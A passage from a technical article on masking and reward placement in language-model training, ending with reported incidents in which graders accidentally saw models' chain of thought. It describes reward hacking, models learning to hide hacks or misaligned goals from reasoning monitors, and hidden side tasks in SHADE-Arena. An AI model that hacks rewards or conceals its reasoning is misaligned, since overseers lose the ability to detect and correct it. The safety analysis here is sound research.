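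This is the same path that let OLMo learn about authors it could not name. The prediction of each reply token depends on the system prompt through attention, so training can lower the loss by making bad advice more likely whenever the quarantine token is in the context. The speaker markers in a chat template are similar. They come before every reply, they are always identical, and a normal loss mask skips the ones that open a turn. The mask does not prevent fine-tuning from tying a behaviour to these markers, and a team that tests the model with another template or system prompt could miss the behaviour.

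O'Brien and colleagues also masked the loss in the earlier stage, wherever the quarantine token was the target, so that the model would respond to the token without learning to write it. An otherwise identical model trained without this mask was more misaligned in ordinary use, and they do not know why. The whole method is fragile. It did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token.

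### Blocked attention and copied content

An attention mask is the natural way to stop a model from using a passage, but it has to block every route from the passage to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts the sixth token from the output at position 5, and a developer blocks position 5 from reading position 3 at every layer. Position 5 can still get information from position 3 by reading position 4, which can read position 3 at an earlier layer. Blocking position 5 at only some layers is weaker still, because anything it reads from position 3 at an unblocked layer stays in its residual stream.

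Researchers know this problem from attention knockout, a method Geva and colleagues proposed for finding where a model moves information. They gave GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) about 1,200 factual prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They then blocked the last token from attending to the subject's name in a window of nine neighbouring layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

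A large drop shows that the link mattered in those layers. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have moved the content earlier or by another route. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) describes this happening in prompts with labeled examples. The early layers gather each example's content into its label word, and the deep layers read it from there. Blocking the deep layers' access to the example's text would come too late to stop this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) gives leakage between positions as the reason for blocking attention in two layers instead of one.

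Even a wide window can miss the link. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that reads images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside every heart, for instance. After writing a letter, the model writes a comma, and at the comma it has to work out which panel comes next. Gandikota and colleagues blocked the comma from reading the letter just before it:

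| Layers with the link blocked | Correct next letter |
|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 96.9% |
| 20 to 35 | 96.9% |
| all | 27.4% |

When the link was blocked everywhere, the model usually wrote the same letter again. Someone who tested only one of the two layer ranges would have concluded that the link hardly mattered, even though each range covers at least 16 of the 36 layers.

The model could also work out its place in the list without this link, by using the image at either the letter or the comma. Blocking access to the image at the letter left 91.4% of answers correct, and blocking it at the comma left 98.6%, but blocking it at both left only 18.2%.

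To hide a passage completely, developers have to stop every later token from reading it at every layer. Replacing the passage in the input, as Rathi and Radford did, is usually simpler and less error-prone. In models without ordinary attention, replacement may be the only practical choice. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that cutting the flow between two chosen tokens is difficult in Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state and has no table of attention weights to edit.

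### Several texts in one sequence

Training texts vary in length, and padding wastes computation, so many teams pack several texts into one long sequence. An ordinary causal mask blocks only later tokens, so the tokens in each text can attend to all the texts before it. The first text is unaffected, and the last has the largest amount of unrelated material in its context.

O'Brien and colleagues packed 18,447 conversations into about 60 training steps of four sequences each, or roughly 77 conversations per sequence. Under an ordinary causal mask, tokens in the last conversation of such a sequence could attend to 76 earlier pieces of risky advice. A model can predict more bad advice from that context alone, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the connection with the system prompt. Only the first conversation in each sequence resembles deployment, where the model would normally process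 one conversation at a time.

The loss curve gives no warning. Loss may even fall faster, because earlier examples in the same format make later ones easier to predict. A separator between texts doesn't solve the problem either, since the model can read past it. The remedy is an attention mask that also checks which text each token belongs to:

$$M_{rc}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } d(r)=d(c)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

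where $d(r)$ is the number of the text that contains position $r$. The loss needs attention too. The output at the last token of one text would otherwise have to predict the first token of the next, so the loss mask should skip that first token. Models that carry a running state need a reset at each boundary.

### Filling in hidden words

Some language models are bidirectional, meaning that each token can read the tokens on both sides. Developers usually train them by hiding random words and asking the model to restore them. In the France example, a bidirectional model that has to restore "Paris" can use the words before it and the full stop after it:

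$$-\log p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2,x_4,x_5)$$

If a developer applies the same objective to a causal model with the usual one-place shift, the output at position 2 has to predict token 3. That output can read only "France" and "capital", so the loss becomes

$$-\log p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction. The marker that hides "Paris" comes too late to affect this prediction. It affects only later predictions, which lose the information the hidden word would have provided. Over a long text, the model trains on the usual task with fewer targets and some of the context hidden. Removing the shift, so that position 3 predicts its own hidden word, lets the model see the marker but still nothing to the right of it. The loss will fall in either version. Developers who want a causal model to fill gaps usually rearrange the text instead, so that the words after the gap come before the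 point where the model fills it.

The same limit affects classifiers that label text token by token. Only later words in a sentence may reveal whether "virus" refers to a disease or to computer security, and a causal model's vector for "virus" cannot reflect them. Rathi and Radford needed context from both sides to label medical tokens. They first trained a 65-million-parameter bidirectional model to fill in hidden words, and a classifier built on it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.834. They then trained two causal models of 61 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their vectors for each token. That raised the score to 0.880, and larger pairs reached 0.894. The 61-million-parameter pair had nearly twice as many parameters in total as the bidirectional model, so the change in training objective may not explain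 the whole gain. Still, developers can get two-sided context from causal models by combining two that read in opposite directions.

### Sending updates to chosen weights

A loss mask throws away the training signal from a token. Gradient masking keeps the signal and confines it to weights that developers can delete later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general version of the idea. For each internal value $a$, their code computes

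$$x=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $m$ is a mask that depends on the training data and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which passes on a value but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. The two parts always add up to $a$, so the model's predictions don't change. The gradient on its way back to $a$ is multiplied by $m$, and a mask of zero blocks it.

In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. For 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", they directed the updates to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units. Loss rose by 1.69 on a set of biology texts relevant to weapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. They repaired it with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training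 on two of the biology texts. Loss ended 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on the biology texts.

When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen words out of the measurement, most of the biology gap remained, at 0.17. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved units handle part of a topic, the model also uses them for related text that nobody labelled, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same things.

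Their mask had a gap, however. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, point out that blocking the gradient at an internal value does not protect all the weights around it. A feed-forward step first computes $a=\sigma(W_1x)$ and then $y=W_2a$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The gradient for the second set of weights is

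$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,a^\top$$

Blocking the gradient at $a$ protects the weights in $W_1$ that produce the blocked units. But text about the unwanted topic still updates the weights in $W_2$ that take those units as input, because the update to $W_2$ depends on the value of $a$ and the gradient at $y$, and the mask changes neither. The mask also cuts the backward path to earlier layers, which distorts their updates.

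Shilov and colleagues moved the mask from the internal values to the weights. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes all gradients as usual, then sets those of the protected weights to zero before the optimiser uses them. For text known to be safe, it also switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass, so the model learns to work without them. This second part does change the model's predictions.

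The first test of the method used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

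A second test removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Selective gradient masking reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. At any level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered articles. It took 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain the lost knowledge, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model treated with RMU took 50 steps. Selective gradient masking required about 5% to 6% more computation. The earlier method of Cloud and colleagues was much less efficient, and its losses at the end of training were similar to those a lightly filtered model reached one-fifth of the way through its training.

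These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, so the results are weak evidence of whether the method would remove a dangerous skill from a large model. Closing the gap by stopping unwanted text from updating $W_2$ also made the models worse on general text.

Gradient masking also has to begin before the model learns the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests the same rule on a model that had already finished pretraining. The researchers added removable groups of weights, called experts, sent the updates from hazardous text to them, and then deleted the experts. With gradient masking alone, the remaining model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The mask had kept new hazardous text from changing the original weights, but those weights still held what the model had learned in pretraining.

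## Rewards placed on the wrong token

In reinforcement learning, the loss mask only determines which tokens an update covers. Each of those tokens also needs an advantage, but a grader usually gives a single score for the whole response. The training code has to read that score at the right position, attach it to the right token and pass it back to the earlier ones. If it uses the wrong position, it will usually read some other number there and continue without raising an error.

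### From one score to many advantages

Many graders are reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences to output a score instead of a next token. A reward model computes a score at every position, and the training code keeps the one at the last real token. In the France example, this is position 5, the end-of-sequence token. The code then makes a list of rewards, one per response token. Each entry holds that token's share of the KL penalty, and the last entry also includes the score.

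Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, trains a value function $V$ alongside the model to predict how much reward is still to come. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use these predictions to calculate advantages. They start with the change at each step:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

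Here $r_t$ is the reward for the token chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the text before and after that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. $\delta_t$ is positive when the step went better than the value function had predicted. The generalised advantage estimate adds up these differences from step $t$ to the last step, $T$:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

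The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later differences count. At $\lambda=1$ the later value predictions cancel, which leaves the discounted sum of actual rewards minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate introduces no bias even if the value function is poor, but it is noisy. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so a later reward can affect the token only through the prediction $V(s_{t+1})$. Developers of language models commonly set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

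### A reward one position too late

DeepSpeed-Chat is Microsoft's open-source code for training models on human feedback. In issue 996 on its repository, DeepSpeedExamples, the user CZH-THU reported that the code attaches the reward to a position that the loss mask removes. The issue, *Compute_rewards in PPO*, shows no reply from a maintainer.

CZH-THU's toy example has two prompt tokens (101 and 102), three response tokens (103, 104 and 105) and some padding. The output at token 104 predicts token 105, so the final reward of 2.5 belongs to that output. The code puts it on the next one, which predicts padding:

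| | Predicts 103 | Predicts 104 | Predicts 105 | Predicts padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward, including KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 2.504 |
| Value | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Reported advantage | 1.495 | 1.176 | 0.948 | 0.704 |

According to CZH-THU, this means that the most important reward never contributes to the update. The mask does delete the loss term for the padding position. But the reward also enters the advantages of the earlier tokens, and the reported figures follow from the formula with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. For token 105:

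$$\delta=0.004+0.99\times1.8-1.5=0.286$$

$$\hat A=0.286+0.99\times0.95\times0.704=0.948$$

In a correct calculation, the reward sits one position earlier and the value after the end of the response is zero, because there is no more reward to come. The advantage for token 105 is then $2.504-1.5=1.004$. CZH-THU's suggested fix changes one line, which moves the reward but on its own leaves the value of 1.8 in place after the end:

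| Calculation | Token 103 | Token 104 | Token 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.495 | 1.176 | 0.948 |
| Reward moved, value after the end set to zero | 1.545 | 1.229 | 1.004 |
| Reward moved, value after the end left at 1.8 | 1.627 | 1.316 | 1.096 |

The reported advantages are 3% to 6% too low, so the reward is not lost, but the error would be very hard to notice in a training run. For token 105, the extra step removes 0.149 of the reward's 2.5 points, and the value at the extra position adds back 0.089. The one-line fix makes the advantages 5% to 9% too high, which is a larger error than the original.

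The size of the error depends on $\lambda$. With the reward one position late, an extra point of reward adds $\gamma\lambda$ to the advantage of token 105 instead of 1. This product is 0.94 in the example, and would be 0.99 at $\lambda=1$ and about 0.5 at $\lambda=0.5$.

At $\lambda=0$ the reward would add nothing to the advantage, which would stay at 0.286 whatever score the grader gave. The reward could still affect the advantage if the value function learned to predict it at the extra position, since $\delta$ for token 105 includes that value. But if the value function trains under the same mask, no loss term compares that value with the reward. Training fits each remaining value to its own KL term plus the next value, so the grader's score would never reach the advantage.

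Developers often start the value function as a copy of the reward model, so the value at the extra position would begin close to the missing score. Training might then seem to work for a while, even though no new score would reach it.

The simplest methods avoid this fault because they give every token of a response the same advantage, rather than placing the score at a particular position.

### Rewards that fade over long responses

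A reward at the right position can still fail to reach the start of a response. With $\gamma=1$, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) multiplies the reward by $\lambda$ for each step back from it. At $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 steps before the end gets 0.6% of the reward directly, and one 1,000 steps before the end gets practically none. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces the 0.95 setting to simulated robots and video games, where rewards build up along the way. An accurate value function would make up for the fading, but its training targets usually use the same $\lambda$, so it also has trouble learning about the reward.

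Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found a second problem with starting the value function from the reward model. The reward model has learned to score finished responses at the end-of-sequence token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens because the text is incomplete. When used as predictions of the final reward, these scores rise as the response goes on, so every step looks like an improvement. Early tokens get the largest advantages because they have the most steps after them. In the experiments, this led the model to write shorter and shorter responses.

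Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO. It scored 41.9% when they pretrained the value function on responses from a fixed model and set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value function's targets but below 1 for the policy update.

A version without separate settings for $\lambda$ scored 29.4%. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those Yuan and colleagues report for $\lambda=1$ in both places, so it is probably the same set-up. If so, the reward did not fade in that run either, and the rest of the gap comes from noisier policy updates, not fading. The results support the two changes together but don't isolate the effect of fading.

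### Scores read at the wrong position

A reward model's scores can change a lot from one token to the next. In an example from Hugging Face, the scores for a summary that ends "leave me alone?" are −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. Only the last score is meaningful, because the training loss applied only there, but code that reads one position early would still get a believable number.

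Code usually finds the end of a response by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. A script by the developer vwxyzjn does this after skipping the prompt, whose length the caller has to supply. The skip matters because prompts are often padded on the left, while responses are padded on the right. If the caller gives a prompt length of zero for a left-padded batch, the search stops at position 0 and steps back to −1. In Python, index −1 refers to the last item in the row, so there is no error. If the row ends in padding, the code returns the score for a padding token. The script also replaces padding with token 0 before running the reward model. In the vocabulary of Pythia, the model family in this example, token 0 is the end-of-sequence token, so the resulting score could look normal.

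If one token serves as both padding and end-of-sequence, the search stops at the real end of the response and returns the score for the question mark.

The same line of code can also be right or wrong depending on how the model treats padding. OpenAI's 2019 code always read the score from the last slot of the row. In an example that Hugging Face printed from that code, two padding tokens after a word produced the same output as the word, so reading the last slot would be harmless even when it held padding. A developer who copied the line into software without this property would get a score for padding.

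The correct position also depends on how the developers trained the reward model. According to one of Hugging Face's two guides, OpenAI's later summarisation code reads the score just before the end-of-sequence token. According to the other, it reads the score at that token. Either position can work if the reward model learned to score there. Problems arise when a team combines a reward model from one project with the code that reads its score from another.

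Moving the padding should hardly affect the score. Hugging Face tested a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters and measured an average difference of about 0.0005 between scores with left and right padding, so a much larger difference would suggest that the code was reading the wrong position. *get_rewards_ppo*, a function in PyTorch's fine-tuning library, lets the caller pass in the positions of the last valid tokens.

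### Truncated responses scored as if complete

A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so the reward model has no valid score for it. The code searches for padding, finds none, and uses the score at the last token instead. Cutting the summary above after "alone" would have given it a score of −1.83, and cutting it one token later would have given it 0.24. Truncated text can also score well. In an example from Hugging Face, a response without an end-of-sequence token scored 1.35, while the human-written summary of the same post scored −1.66.

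Hugging Face gives a fixed reward of −1 to every response without an end-of-sequence token. OpenAI's 2019 code had a similar rule for responses with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

A fixed penalty works only if it is low compared with the scores for complete responses. Hugging Face shifts its reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero, but individual scores vary widely. In the same set of examples, a complete summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.42. If the length limit had cut that summary off, the −1 rule would have given it a higher reward.

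### Tool outputs treated as the model's own words

When a model uses tools, the training sequence includes text the model did not write. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query between special tags, then the software runs the search and inserts three Wikipedia passages into the sequence. The model continues from there and may search again before it answers. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one.

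Without a mask, the policy gradient treats the retrieved passages as the model's actions. A correct answer makes the model more likely to write the passages it was given, and a wrong answer makes it less likely to. Neither change teaches it to search or reason better. Jin and colleagues masked the retrieved tokens in both the policy loss and the KL penalty, then compared the result with an unmasked run. The scores are the share of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO:

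| Test | Retrieved tokens masked | Not masked |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.388 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 |
| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 |

The unmasked model did worse than the masked one on every test, but its average of 0.343 still beat the 0.304 of a model given search results with each question and the 0.276 of one trained by reinforcement learning without search. A team that ran only the unmasked version could reasonably have concluded that its method worked, without learning that masking would have raised the average by nine points.

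When the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software in *Search-R1* also inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The model didn't write that sentence either, so the mask has to exclude it.

Some developers deliberately train on tool outputs. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, describes two methods, ECHO and PaW, that combine reinforcement learning on the model's own tokens with supervised learning on the tools' responses. The supervised learning is meant to teach the model to predict how its environment will react. In effect, it gives the tool tokens a constant positive advantage, whether or not the model solves the task. In the unmasked version of *Search-R1*, the tool tokens' advantage depended instead on the final answer, so the same passage could become more likely after one attempt and less likely after another.

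### Training on tokens the model never sampled

Even with a correct mask, the tokens in the training sequence may differ from those the model wrote. This can happen whenever software converts the model's tokens to text and back. LMSYS Org's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo". The tokeniser then encodes the finished word as a single token, "Hello". The text is identical, but the update now changes the probability of a token the model did not choose.

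This is rarely a problem in single-turn training, where the software that runs the model can pass its tokens straight to the trainer. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, usually run inside a separate program called a harness. The harness exchanges text with the model, and many harnesses never receive the token numbers. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes how tool calls add to the problem. The software parses the model's tool call into a structured object, and the chat template later writes it out again, possibly with different spacing. Some parsers also repair mistakes in the model's formatting. When they do, the training text contains a correct tool call that the model never wrote, so training cannot correct the mistake.

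Qwen3 drops the reasoning from before the latest user message, which can also cause problems partway through a task. Some harnesses send terminal output or error notices as user messages, and after each one Qwen3 drops more of the reasoning that led to its earlier actions. If the trainer builds its sequence from the final conversation, it evaluates those actions as if the model had taken them without reasoning first.

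Developers can avoid stitching the steps together by training on each model call as a separate example. But a typical software task takes 30 to 50 calls, and each call repeats most of the earlier text. LMSYS Org estimates that joining the calls into one sequence cuts computation by a factor of about ten, so developers have a strong reason to do it.

The more common remedy is to keep the original token numbers. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them alongside the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends adding the model's tokens to a running list and never converting them back from text. The code still decodes them to check whether the model has called a tool, but it tokenises only the tool's reply and adds that to the list. It can build the loss mask at the same time, because the source of each piece is known. *Polar* (2026), a system for training agents in existing harnesses,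 likewise copies the sampled tokens directly and computes the loss only on those.

Hugging Face's method requires a chat template that leaves the earlier text unchanged when a tool's reply is added. Of the 19 model families Hugging Face tested, 18 met this condition. Qwen3 did not, because its template removed thinking tags from the earlier text, but a one-line change fixed it.

Some models need small corrections where their output joins the next message. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating a marker for the next speaker, but the harness may then insert a message from a different speaker. Miles, the training software that LMSYS Org describes, replaces the marker with the correct one and sets its loss mask to zero, so the model doesn't train on a token it didn't generate.

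The sources explain the damage from re-tokenisation more than they measure it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the mismatch degrades the model if developers don't correct it, and vLLM attributes unstable training to it. The fault is not always silent, since Hugging Face describes occasional spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about array shapes.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, gives the most concrete figures, which cover any mismatch between the software that samples tokens and the software that trains on them. In the model's training runs, a severe mismatch in a few tokens, or even one, often made a whole sequence collapse. The sampling software might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training software only 0.01, while the average difference for the other tokens was around 0.001. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one such token would raise the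 average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014, so the developers filtered the data by looking at individual tokens. Re-tokenisation could plausibly produce mismatches of this kind, though the report includes no separate test of this.

Keeping the token numbers doesn't help when the harness rewrites the history. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace old steps with a summary when they near the model's length limit. After that, no single sequence contains both the model's earlier actions and the context for its later ones. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and computing the loss only on what follows. On a long task with regular summaries, this can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

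## Rewards that act on the reasoning as well as the answer

In models that reason before they answer, a reward on exactly the right token can still change the chain of thought, even when the developers meant to leave it alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all try to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, because they want to read it for signs of misbehaviour.

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task or its grading. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a second language model could catch reward hacking far more effectively when it also read the first model's chain of thought, rather than only its actions and outputs. They also showed that a model trained against this monitor's verdict can keep hacking while writing reasoning that the monitor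 passes. They therefore proposed training only against monitors that have no access to the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring the chain of thought as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Rewards meant only for the answer can still affect the reasoning. Sometimes the training software passes the chain of thought to the grader by mistake. Fixing that bug doesn't prevent feedback spillover, through which rewards can change the reasoning even when the grader receives only the answer.

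### Graders that received the reasoning by mistake

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought and its answer as one sequence of tokens, so the training code has to remove the reasoning before it calls the grader. If it doesn't, the grader still returns a score and training continues.

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the public report on that model's testing, to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (complete attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering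 problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists further cases. A separate, earlier error had also exposed the reasoning in Opus 4.6, in less than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic noticed that error, while the larger one continued undetected. Redwood thinks even the small error could plausibly have affected behaviour, because the samples were concentrated near the end of training. Graders also had access to the reasoning in Claude Opus 4, but this seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid it.

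Readers later added two more models in comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. The fault affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Claude Opus 4.8.

One commenter objected that giving the grader access to the reasoning does no harm by itself. In tasks like these, the grader only has to check whether the model completed the work, so the reasoning should not have affected the reward. This is right for a program that only compares a final answer with a stored one, but doubtful for a language model acting as grader. Another commenter replied that developers often give such graders general rules for how the model should behave, and a grader with those rules would mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account at least partly supports this reply. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which Anthropic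 accepts would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason about a task without writing the reasoning down and to keep a secret while working. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words in that domain. On SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable increase in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. A similar internal test showed no clear change.

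These results cannot isolate the effect of the fault. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6, its natural comparison, had the same fault. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is a little more informative because exposure fell sharply between them. Neither the rate of undetected side tasks in SHADE-Arena nor the results of a set of monitorability tests changed significantly. Opus 4.8 did have the least controllable chain of thought of any Anthropic model in some time, meaning it was worse at shaping its reasoning when instructed to. These results are consistent with the fault having little effect, but successive models also differ in many other ways.

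Anthropic's safety argument doesn't depend heavily on the answer. The company has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It relies on the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Redwood accepts that protecting the chain of thought was therefore not a top priority, and does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It criticizes the process, speculating that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

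### A training run in which the hacking went quiet

Google has published the clearest measurement of what a penalty on the reasoning can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

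| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Google later removed the grader's access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

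If the solution features rise in proportion to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start become 126 at the end. The number the model doesn't mention grows from about 11 to 46, while the number it does mention falls from about 89 to 80. That 10% drop is too small to explain the 61% drop in hacking terms, so the model probably also described many of the hacks it still mentioned in fewer or milder words. Anyone monitoring the run by counting these terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the hacking was getting worse.

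Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The comparison run makes the case much stronger than a before-and-after measurement would. But one small run isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect in a production model where the fault affects only a few per cent of episodes.

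### What OpenAI's null result can rule out

OpenAI found the same kind of fault in its own models when it scanned past training runs with a new automatic detection system. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood saw in draft. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, language-model graders had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes. Redwood had earlier criticised Anthropic's incidents and praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this fault, so even well-informed outsiders had seen no sign of it in the models' behaviour.

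OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It gave two main reasons:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores the graders gave.
- A score for monitorability, which tests how well an observer can detect particular behaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

OpenAI also repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

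Redwood mostly agrees. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It rules out a large effect that standard measurements would detect, but not a rare one. In a scenario Redwood describes, which would fit all of OpenAI's published results, the model mentions in its reasoning in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it wants power it should not have. The grader marks down those trajectories and treats all others normally. Over the run, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning, and hence the monitorability score, stays the same.

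The comparison between graders could easily miss this. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood points out that the difference in prompts alone might cause disagreement on 3% of cases, so the test could not exclude a further 1% due to the reasoning. In 10,000 scored responses, for example, differences in the prompt would produce about 300 disagreements, give or take 17 by chance, so 10 more caused by the reasoning would be too few to detect.

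Training is more sensitive than this comparison to a consistent bias in the grader. Disagreements caused by a prompt's wording have no consistent connection with what the reasoning contains, so their effects on the reasoning largely cancel over many updates. If a grader always marks down the same kind of remark, the effects add up because they all push the model in the same direction.

The scale of the training also matters. In Redwood's scenario, the grader penalises 0.1% of 1.5% of the trajectories. (Redwood gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, but it is 1.5 in 100,000.) Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens, which may be as many as many experiments on this question use in total. OpenAI treats the real figure as commercially sensitive.

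Redwood suggests a better measurement: the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If this ratio were 1/10,000, Redwood would expect $N$ trajectories to change the chain of thought about as much as $N/10{,}000$ trajectories in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. This linear rule follows from the basic policy gradient when updates are small, but it is uncertain whether it holds in large training runs.

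OpenAI also deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments. The amounts of grading it tried did not substantially change the properties of the reasoning it measured, and all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but is less sure about rare remarks on misaligned goals, which training might suppress at a different speed.

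Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the fault suppressed remarks of this kind. If it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would still usually reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The main damage would be that developers missed early signs that a model had goals they didn't intend. Redwood also thinks OpenAI's case depends on trust and would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing only favourable results.

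### How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

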